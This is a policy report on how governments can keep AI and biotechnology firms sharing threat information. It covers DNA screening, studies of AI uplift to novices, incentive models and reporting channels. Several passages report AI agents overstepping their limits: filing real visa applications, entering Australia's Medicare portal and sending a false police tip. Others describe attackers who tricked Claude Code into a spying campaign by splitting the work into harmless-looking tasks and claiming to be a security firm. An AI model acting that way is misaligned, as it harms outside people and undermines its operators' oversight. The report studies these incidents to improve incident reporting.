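# Keeping private AI and biotechnology firms engaged as national security partners

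## What governments and firms each hold, and what partnership means

A national security partnership between a government and private firms is a lasting arrangement in which each side supplies information, expertise, money, equipment or legal authority that the other lacks. Governments have run such arrangements with airlines, telephone companies and arms makers for decades. They are harder to run in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology (the use of cells, genes and biological molecules to make products), because private firms build the most capable AI models and own most of biotechnology's tools, data and factories. Most of these firms' customers are also civilians. A government that wants to keep their products from attackers needs the help of companies that it does not own and that could mostly do without its business.

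Much of the exchange concerns threat information, meaning facts about who is trying to cause harm, how, and with which tools. Intelligence agencies hold some of these facts and companies hold others, and neither side can easily see the other's records.

### What each kind of firm can see or do

- Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can monitor what users ask, so they are often the first to notice a person seeking help with a weapon. They also know what an unreleased model can do, and they can refuse a request or close an account without asking a court.
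- Makers of biological design tools build AI models that work on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They know which data went into a tool and which of its designs worked. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to compose 16 working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A maker that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of its view of the users.
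- DNA synthesis companies manufacture DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as a text file. They see both the sequence and the buyer. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls them "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".
- Contract manufacturers (CDMOs) develop and make drugs or biological products for other firms. They have the production lines and trained staff that a vaccine campaign would need at short notice, and they know how much of that capacity stands idle.
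- Sequencing companies read the DNA in samples and sell the machines that do so. They can pick up an unfamiliar pathogen in sewage or in a patient's sample, and some hold very large collections of genetic data.

Biotechnology firms vary more than the list suggests. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, warned in *Biotech Matters* (2024), a commentary series from the Washington think tank CNAS, that the word "biotechnology" covers firms with almost nothing in common. A large pharmaceutical company is heavily regulated, while a start-up that turns waste into energy may care about government mainly as a customer. They deal with different agencies and worry about different competitors, so an offer that attracts one may not interest the other.

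### What only a government has

Governments hold classified intelligence that firms lack. A synthesis company may find an order odd, but it cannot know whether the buyer already appears in an intelligence file. Little is public even about state weapons programmes. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reports that some participants doubted official assessments of those programmes because so little public information corroborates them.

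The second asset governments hold is legal power. A government can search, prosecute, ban a purchase, require a licence or shield a firm from lawsuits. It can also attach conditions to its money. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* describes a US policy, dated July 2026, on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Institutions that break its rules risk losing their federal funding and being barred from receiving more for up to five years.

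Government funding matters most where no ordinary market exists, as with a vaccine against a disease that may never appear. But it can be unreliable. In one of Danzig's examples, the United States built up experience and infrastructure for a new smallpox vaccine after the attacks of 2001, then largely dismantled the effort once the emergency had passed.

Governments are responsible for public safety. A firm can go bankrupt or leave a market, but the state still has to run hospitals, trace outbreaks and answer to voters.

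### How AI and made-to-order DNA bear on a biological attack

Steph Guerra, a biologist who worked on AI model evaluation for the US government before joining the research organisation RAND (2026), divides the ways AI could help an attacker into uplift, circumvention and novelty. Uplift means that a model lowers the barriers to getting a weapon, for instance by guiding an untrained person through laboratory work. Circumvention means that it helps a buyer evade controls on dangerous materials. Novelty means that it helps design an agent not found in nature, to which people may have no immunity. Participants at the Livermore workshop were less alarmed about terrorists in particular, noting that a usable weapon also requires storage, transport and delivery, and that almost no terrorist organisation appears to want one.

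The same technology could also help defend against an attack. Defenders start at a disadvantage because pathogens copy themselves, while people must make each dose of a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. AI might reduce that disadvantage by detecting an outbreak sooner, helping to trace its origin and shortening the search for a treatment. Many at Livermore thought AI might be the only plausible way to keep pace. So far these benefits are mostly hoped for, and they depend on data and laboratories as much as on models.

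DNA synthesis screening checks orders at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. The company compares the ordered sequence with sequences known to be dangerous, verifies the customer's identity, and queries or refuses suspicious orders. Screening was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article that relays reporting by *Science*, the government announced that day that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days.

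Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress, but it has gaps. The rule covers only sequences of 50 bases (the "letters" of DNA) or more. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use or ways of altering DNA that need no synthesis. Nor does it cover privately funded buyers, a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close. Comparing sequences with a list also misses dangerous ones that resemble nothing on it. Ram describes a federal move to address this by screening sequences for what they do.

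Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, so that each firm would see only a harmless fragment. Only someone able to compare orders across firms would see the whole.

### How strong is the evidence that AI helps novices?

The best public experiment is fairly reassuring about models that are now more than a year old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with the safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

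The main measure, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates, with AI to without, is wide. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues later ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with AI, but that interval also included no effect. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

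Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the transcripts and notebooks and found that one reason the models helped so little was that they often gave wrong advice. In the DNA assembly task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The need for practised hands may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it had seemed, although the people who got the materials right may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

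The gain looks much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of such tasks, and novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The study used small groups (10 people without a science background and 47 with one), and answering questions is not the same as growing a virus. Researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that develops tests of AI models' biological abilities, worked on both this study and the transcript analysis, so the two are not fully independent signs of higher risk.

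Newer trials are still inconclusive. The AI developer Reflection ran a small one before releasing its Beam model and published the result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but it says the study is not statistically significant. Comparing two models also shows little about what either adds to an ordinary web search. Reflection's laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage, and no completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

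Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than having found that the models would help, and a firm may have commercial reasons to sound either cautious or reassuring. Still, these firms can examine unreleased models and real misuse attempts, and outsiders who want to check their judgement need access that only the firms can give.

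### Four forms of relationship

In a voluntary relationship, the firm chooses to take part and can stop. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is an example, since no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to offer it support. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will receive £100 million in public funding. OpenAI is to add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Both companies also promise trusted access, meaning that vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does.

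A contract binds a firm to duties it accepted in return for something. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, American airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies and get access to government business in exchange. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood Randall, proposes a similar reserve for biotechnology, covering computing power, design work and manufacturing.

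Regulation binds every firm of a given kind, whether or not it has agreed. For example, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

Unlike general regulation, compulsion targets particular firms, and it does not need their consent. The BIOSECURE Act of December 2025 tells the White House budget office to list biotechnology companies "of concern" and bars federal agencies from buying from them. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains* gives December 2026 as the deadline for the first list. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved a comparable power, the supply chain risk designation.

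The same activity can take several of these forms over time. Screening began as a voluntary practice, became a condition of federal research money, and may become a statutory duty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cites industry support for binding rules as one reason for this momentum. Firms that already pay for screening have reason to support such rules because they lose business to competitors that don't screen.

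### The main bodies

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government under voluntary agreements.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has the job of putting the new DNA screening policy into practice.
- The Department of Health and Human Services leads on public health; its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for the development of emergency drugs and vaccines.
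- The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, most of which is in private hands.
- The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys technology and supplies emergency capacity when civilian systems run short.
- The US national laboratories, Livermore among them, do classified and unclassified research and can host work with firms.
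- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government; Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency of its type.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading AI developers work out shared safety practices and deal with governments.

### Different aims, different clocks

The Livermore workshop brought together people from government, the military, universities and industry on 18 and 19 March 2026. Buchanan and colleagues summarize participants' views without names or counts, so readers cannot tell how many firms hold a given opinion.

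Participants thought the two sides often pursued different objectives. Firms want speed, growth, market share, intellectual property and, for start-ups, survival. Officials want to deter attacks, trace them, prevent misuse and keep supply chains working over the long run. Participants did not treat these aims as incompatible. But a security requirement that a large company can handle may threaten a young one's survival, and several participants thought policymakers underestimate this.

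Governments, like firms, can be short-sighted, even though their responsibilities run for decades. Participants complained of four-year political cycles and uncertain funding, and Danzig had written two years earlier that government priorities are "commonly seasonal, rarely perennial". Private-sector participants therefore wanted a credible sign of sustained demand, such as multi-year funding from Congress, before making large commitments. Others doubted that agencies would ask for the money in time.

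The summary describes trust between government and industry as weak. Industry experts named classification as a major barrier because it denies them the data they need to test and improve their work. Participants suggested moving more people between the two sectors, building shared evaluation methods and setting up trusted channels for information. Danzig had also described distance and suspicion, noting that companies withhold data and business plans from officials because they fear regulation, competitors or political attack.

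## Working out why a firm holds information back

An official who wants more information from a firm has to find out what is stopping it from sharing before offering it anything. A firm may stay silent because it fears regulators, fears its competitors or has nobody free to write a report, and these cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. A company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit won't report more because the form is shorter, and legal protection won't help one that has no staff to spare.

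### A rule for a single report

A simple cost-benefit rule helps with the diagnosis. A firm that cares only about money will share a piece of information if

b > c + pL

- b is the firm's private benefit, meaning whatever it gains because it shared. Warnings that it would have received anyway do not count.
- c is the cost of reporting, such as staff time and legal review.
- p is the probability that disclosure causes the firm a loss, for instance because the report leaks or a regulator uses it against the firm.
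- L is the size of that loss, which might include lost customers, damages and a lower share price.

Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss, or the average loss per report if the firm made many similar ones.

Here is an example with invented figures. A company discovers that a customer has tried to use its service to make something dangerous. Reporting the attempt would benefit the company by $0.2 million and cost $0.05 million to do properly. If the disclosure went wrong, the company would lose $10 million. At a 5% chance of this, the expected loss is $0.5 million and the total cost is $0.55 million, so the company stays silent. At a 1% chance, the total cost falls to $0.15 million, so the company reports the attempt. The company breaks even when the chance is 1.5%.

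The company's calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone else, because the company receives none of it. Suppose the report would also spare the public $2 million of expected harm. The total benefit is then $2.2 million, and the cost is $0.55 million even in the riskier case, so the report is well worth making. To change the company's decision, a government only has to cover the company's own shortfall of $0.35 million.

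The government could make reporting worthwhile for this company by raising the private benefit above $0.55 million, cutting the probability of a loss below 1.5%, or limiting the loss to less than $3 million. Simplifying the paperwork would not be enough, even if it made the report free to file, because the expected loss alone is more than twice the benefit.

Real firms do not publish these numbers, and a firm that hopes for a subsidy or immunity has a reason to exaggerate them. Its behavior is better evidence. If its staff will describe an incident by telephone but not in writing, they are probably worried that a written record could leak or be used in court. If it reports suspicious customers but never a failure of its own safeguards, the likely obstacle is how much it would lose by disclosing one. A firm that joins every meeting and contributes nothing may be short of staff, or it may have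 noticed that it gets the other members' warnings whether or not it contributes.

### Free-riding on other firms' reports

Economists use the term free-riding for enjoying a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models the problem for ordinary cybersecurity. In the model, two firms each hold data that attackers want, and a breach costs a firm a fixed sum, whatever happens to the other firm. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. A firm therefore keeps spending until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by exactly one dollar. When one firm shares information, part of what it has learned from its own spending also protects the other firm, at no charge.

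Suppose first that somebody can force both firms to share. Each then spends no more than before, and usually less. In the simplest version of the model, each dollar of effort that one firm shares replaces a dollar of the other's own spending. If two identical firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each passes on half of what it learns (these figures are also invented), then each spends about $6.7 million and receives help worth $3.3 million, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

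Under other assumptions, sharing can make a firm more or less safe. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits, because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. But the calculation counts only the two firms' costs, so it excludes any harm the extra breaches would do to other people.

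When each of the two firms in the model decides how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Sharing a report doesn't improve a firm's own security. It only lets the other firm spend less on security, which leaves that firm with less information to share in return. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said that their company told nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said that it told an information-sharing centre (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information with each other and with government. These figures are consistent with the model, but fear of publicity could also explain them, and they are too old to describe firms today.

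Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more optimistic result by including customers in their model. Two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can drive customers away if the information leaks, but it can also attract them, because buyers have more confidence in two suppliers they know are pooling their knowledge of attacks. If the gain in confidence is strong enough, the firms share some information voluntarily, and more sharing by one leads to more by the other.

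Gal-Or and Ghose find that larger firms share more, since a gain in customers' confidence is worth more to a firm with more sales. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes. In the model, one firm's sharing increases demand for its competitor's product, the competitor raises its price, and the first firm can then charge more as well. This benefit is greatest where firms compete hardest on price. Sharing increases further if one firm commits before the other, which suggests that an official should sign up one large firm before approaching the rest. Even then, firms that pursue their own profit share less than would be best for society, and neither firm shares anything if cooperation puts customers off.

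The two models differ mainly in b, the sender's benefit from reporting. Gordon and colleagues assume that the sender gets no benefit, so even a small cost prevents a report. Gal-Or and Ghose let customers reward the sender. Free-riding therefore threatens a scheme most when firms get nothing back for reporting.

### Where the models fit AI and biotechnology badly

Both models concern attacks that harm the firm itself. Sherwood Randall argues that cybersecurity differs from biosecurity in this basic respect. A hacked company suffers much of the damage, so it has a commercial reason to defend itself. The harm from a biological attack falls almost entirely on the public and governments, even if a company's carelessness contributed to it. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a firm that would lose next to nothing from an incident spends nothing on preventing it, so it has nothing to share even if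 a government forces it to.

AI developers face both kinds of threat. A spy might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the research investment in these weights at billions of dollars. The developer would bear that loss, so the cybersecurity models fit theft fairly well. They fit misuse much less well, such as when a user gets help with a pathogen from the developer's model. An official should expect a company that talks readily about hackers to be reluctant to discuss misuse.

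Biological attacks are also rare. As Sherwood Randall points out, criminals make money from ransomware and stolen data, but there is no comparable business in biological weapons. A bank under constant attack soon learns whether another bank's warning was useful, whereas a DNA synthesis company might contribute to a sharing scheme for years without seeing any such benefit.

It is also unclear whether customers would reward a firm for sharing information. Sherwood Randall cites surveys in which more than 60% of American consumers do not trust companies to develop AI responsibly. A company that disclosed an attempted misuse of its model might look careful to these people, or it might confirm their fears. Gal-Or and Ghose's more hopeful result depends on the first reaction being stronger.

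Finally, neither model includes a government that might punish a firm for what it reports. An agency that receives a warning may also write regulations, award contracts or bring prosecutions, which raises both the chance that a firm will lose by reporting and the amount it could lose.

AI developers may have more reason to cooperate than these models imply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and argues that avoiding one would protect the whole industry's profits and the public's trust in it. But each developer would benefit whether or not it had helped, which is the free-rider problem again. The paper proposes compulsory insurance that would require developers to join a common system for managing risk.

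### Three firms

The cost of writing a report hardly matters to a large AI developer that already employs people to watch for misuse. The possible loss from a badly handled disclosure matters much more. If that loss were $500 million (an invented figure), even a 0.1% chance of it would amount to an expected loss of $0.5 million. Confidentiality and legal protection might therefore make the firm much more willing to share information, whereas cheaper reporting would make little difference.

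The company's decision also depends on what it has found. If it closes the account of a user who asked for help with a virus, it can present this as proof that its safeguards work. If its safeguards failed and only luck prevented harm, disclosing this could embarrass the company or help someone sue it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no voluntary system is likely to make AI developers share near-misses that could hurt their reputation, and that governments will have to require some disclosure. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the paper counts NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation among the successes. The argument is more convincing when a company would be reporting its own mistakes to someone who could punish it.

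Some developers word their commitments so that they can decide later whether to share information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the AI developer xAI at 25% for its commitments to share information with other companies and with government. xAI had written that, on learning of an imminent threat, it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" if it decides that this is warranted. Officials cannot rely on being notified under that wording. The score is weak evidence about xAI's conduct, though, because a cautious lawyer might choose the same wording for a firm that reports nearly everything.

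Suppose that a biotech start-up has $2 million in the bank, enough for nine months. A report that costs $50,000 would use up about a week of that funding. If news of an incident scares off investors before the next funding round, the company will fail.

The decision rule understates this danger by treating a 5% chance of losing $10 million as no worse than a certain loss of $0.5 million. A large company can think this way because it will survive a bad outcome and make many similar decisions. But a start-up may refuse a risk that looks worthwhile on average if one bad outcome would destroy it.

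Money is scarce in fields like biotechnology for reasons unrelated to security. Purser and Singh (2024), whose *Unlocking U.S. Technological Competitiveness* draws on closed-door discussions among investors, entrepreneurs and officials, note that these fields need expensive equipment and materials, while software offers investors higher returns. They also warn that companies will hesitate to put time into joint work, for instance at government laboratories, until they know who will own the resulting intellectual property. For a start-up whose main asset is a patent application or an unpublished method, a report that reveals the method could be as damaging as a lawsuit.

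Compliance falls hardest on such firms, and Buchanan and colleagues name screening demands and unclear rules among the burdens. Sherwood Randall is less sympathetic, saying that most biotechnology firms do not make biosecurity a priority because they concentrate on results and profits. Both descriptions could be true of the same company, and neither is supported by figures. An official could offer free screening software, a named person to call, and help with the first report. A tax credit is of little use to a company with no taxable profits, and a company may no longer exist by the time a grant arrives a year later. A purchase commitment could help more if investors believed in it.

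Exempting small firms altogether would remove the burden, but an attacker could then target an exempt supplier. Reducing the paperwork while keeping the same basic checks would avoid this.

A DNA synthesis company whose rivals do not screen orders bears most of the cost of screening before it has anything to report. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking an order and its buyer costs $8 and that the company fills 100,000 orders a year. It spends $800,000 a year on screening, and a competitor that skips the work can charge less. If the company then refuses a suspicious order, it loses the sale, and the buyer can go to the competitor. The public gains little from the refusal unless other suppliers hear about it.

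Gal-Or and Ghose's finding that competition encourages sharing probably doesn't hold here, because it depends on customers who value their supplier's cooperation with others. A buyer who wants fast delivery and no questions may prefer a company that does not cooperate. A subsidy to the one careful supplier would help keep it in business, but such buyers could still go to its competitors.

The remedy has to cover the rest of the market, but the new US screening policy covers only federally funded buyers. Sherwood Randall recommends making both customer and sequence screening mandatory, which would remove the cost advantage of skipping it, at least among suppliers within the law's reach.

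### Motives that the rule leaves out

Some people inside a firm care about more than profit. A safety researcher who took the job to prevent disasters may press managers to report something even if doing so loses the firm money, and may resign if they refuse. Colleagues who object to working with the military or the police may press managers not to report it. Founders' views can matter even more, especially if they control the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists differing worldviews among the obstacles to cooperation between AI developers, along with mistrust and antitrust law.

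When a firm holds information back out of conviction, offering money may not address its objection and may even offend. A founder who worries that an agency will use the firm's reports to watch political opponents needs enforceable limits on how the agency uses them. A founder who believes the threat is exaggerated needs evidence, which may mean showing a few employees classified intelligence.

Reputation can give a firm a reason to share information or to withhold it. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that a firm may report a breach partly to show customers that it takes security seriously. Public ratings could strengthen that motive. Sherwood Randall cites an independent assessment from July 2026 that gave frontier AI companies no better than a C+ for safety and security. Assessors could encourage reporting by giving companies credit for it, but they would encourage silence if they marked a company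 down for every incident it admitted.

A firm may also have more reason to share when it expects to deal with the same partners again. In Gordon and colleagues' model, two firms each choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other did, but real firms and agencies deal with each other repeatedly. The company that would lose $0.35 million by reporting might still report if the other members would otherwise stop sending it warnings. If those warnings are worth $0.1 million every three months, the company is better off reporting as long as it expects the arrangement to last more than about a year (ignoring interest and the cost of further reports). If it expects the next administration to close the programme before then, the threat of losing the warnings won't persuade it to report. A reliable budget can therefore encourage sharing even if none of the money goes to firms.

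Cutting off firms that receive information but share none is risky in biosecurity, because an agency might withhold a warning that would have led a DNA supplier to stop a dangerous order. It is safer to send urgent warnings to every firm and reserve extras, such as detailed briefings, for those that contribute.

An agency can easily lose firms' trust, and so raise p, through careless sharing or poor security of its own. In January 2003 Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, the company claimed that CERT had passed its reports of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose also describe a hacker who intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and published the details. A firm bases its decision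 on its own estimate of this probability, and other firms will adjust their estimates when they hear such a story.

### Choosing a tool

Paying firms to share information requires particular care. Gordon and colleagues suggest subsidies based on how much a firm shares, but they warn that a badly designed reward could encourage breaches. Paying per report could also lead firms to submit many trivial ones. Sherwood Randall would instead reward firms for independent audits, thorough attempts to defeat their own safeguards, and sequence screening. The rewards would include tax credits, preference in government purchasing, liability protection and priority access to federal test facilities.

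A legal duty to report may lead a company to look less hard for problems, because it must disclose whatever it finds. Such a duty therefore works best together with a duty to monitor or screen.

| Term | Sign that it is the obstacle | Tools that change it |
|---|---|---|
| b, the firm's private benefit | The firm reads other members' warnings and sends none | Intelligence briefings for contributors; news of what a report led to; tax credits; purchasing preference; penalties for silence |
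| c, the cost of reporting | The firm is willing but slow, or has nobody to do the work | One short form; a named contact; free screening software; direct help for small firms |
| p, the probability of a loss | Staff will talk but will not write anything down | Secure channels; anonymous reports; strict limits on who sees a report and how they may use it |
| L, the size of the loss | The firm reports its customers' misconduct but never its own failures | Liability safe harbours; antitrust protection; protection of trade secrets |
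| The public benefit that the firm does not count | The firm does not look for threats, or loses business to competitors that do not look | The same duty to screen, monitor and report for every firm; public funding for the work |

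## Setting up a channel for threat information

A firm that is willing to share information still needs to know what to report, how quickly, to which office and in what form. It also needs something in return, or its willingness won't last. Officials have to settle these points before an emergency, because an engineer who finds something alarming may never have dealt with a government agency. The answers depend on whether the information is going from firms to government, from government to firms, or between firms.

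### From firms to government

Frontier AI developers learn of events that a government might want to know about. A user may try to misuse a model, a model may do something harmful that nobody asked for, or a test may reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it.

The channel needs a threshold for reporting misuse attempts, because most alarming questions are innocent. Suppose, using invented figures, that users have 10 million conversations about biology with a model each month and an automatic filter flags one in a thousand. If ten of the 10,000 flagged conversations come from people who mean harm, an agency that received them all would have to read about a thousand conversations to find each of the ten. The developer can narrow them down with less work, since it can see whether the same user kept rephrasing a refused request or asked how to get past a supplier's checks.

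Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction, suggests in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that firms share patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and the model's answers, and evidence of foreign targeting. She would leave out proprietary information and any logs that identify users. This makes reporting easier to defend to customers, but the police can't stop someone they can't identify, so the channel also needs a lawful way to request a name when a report looks serious.

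For harmful acts by the models themselves, the US government recently supplied a definition. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined NIST in publishing voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence" and has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

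Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. Nobody had hacked the model, so this was not an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target. The guidance covers such events even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes as events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

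The definition excludes an agent that misbehaves because an attacker tricked it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. An executive of the security company Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* This is a serious gap for threat information, because the excluded cases are the ones with a hostile person behind them. A separate White House reporting system may fill it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

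Worrying test results are harder to fit into an incident form, because nothing has happened yet. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a body such as CAISI could receive them and pass them on, for example by telling the Department of Homeland Security that a new model is much better at hacking. Developers may resist sharing these results for competitive reasons. The most important results may also concern unreleased models, since companies often use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that existing testing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release.

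The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Mitiga executive notes that the agents reached the systems of outside organisations, none of which were doing this work. Hospitals that find an agent in their records and DNA synthesis companies that have a suspicious customer also need somewhere to report it.

A developer willing to report a threat has several offices to choose from. The guidance tells firms to meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and invites them to share control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the White House system. US health department guidance directs DNA suppliers to the FBI. A single intake office that forwarded each report to the right agency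 would help small firms most, since they are the least likely to know which agency does what, but a leak from that office would damage every part of the scheme.

The October guidance calls for firms to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. This can take weeks, and a firm that waits until it has finished will warn everyone late. It would be better for firms to send a short notice within a day or two saying what happened, who may be affected and whom to call, and to send the full account later. The full account could also help somebody sue the firm, so its candor will depend partly on the legal protection for firms that share information.

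The agency should then tell the firm what became of its report. At a minimum, it can confirm that someone has read the report and say whether other firms have seen the same thing. A firm that never hears back cannot tell whether it is reporting too much or too little.

### Two cases by date

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless separately, and told the model it was working for a legitimate security company.

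- Mid-September 2025: Anthropic detected suspicious activity.
- The following ten days: it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.
- 13 November 2025: it published its report.

This is the company's own version of events, but it suggests that a developer can act quickly when it is already watching its customers. Information reached other firms more slowly. The public report came out about two months after the attack was detected, and a competitor relying on it would not have known what to look for until then. Some security researchers also complained that the report lacked technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which other defenders could have searched for in their own records.

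The Australian case went worse. It involved an OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance.

- 18 June 2026: the agent gained access to the portal.
- August 2026: OpenAI knew about it.
- 10 September 2026: OpenAI told the Australian government, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the incident, depending on which day in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. Most of the delay therefore came before the company knew. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened only the time after that.

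A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 shows the same pattern more starkly. TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic told the police in early October, within about two weeks of finding out. Hoefer reports that the police still criticised the delay. It made little difference to them whether the time was lost before Anthropic found the tip or afterwards.

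Most existing reporting deadlines start when a firm discovers an incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows 15 days after discovery of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets limits between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. These rules concern more serious events than a stray form or a false tip, and none helps if the firm isn't monitoring for incidents. The October guidance therefore also covers detection methods, such as planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

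### From government to firms

AI developers cannot design safeguards well without knowing what attackers are trying to do. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about biological threats and adds that agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what the models can do. A developer that knows which methods hostile groups have attempted can train its filters to recognise them. Otherwise it has to guess, and it may block a lot of ordinary research while missing the approach an attacker would use.

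Much of the relevant intelligence is classified, and Hersman expects security clearances for company staff to remain slow to obtain and the number of cleared people to stay small. AI companies also employ many foreigners, who generally can't get clearances. She proposes a core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings on the most sensitive subjects for others who need them.

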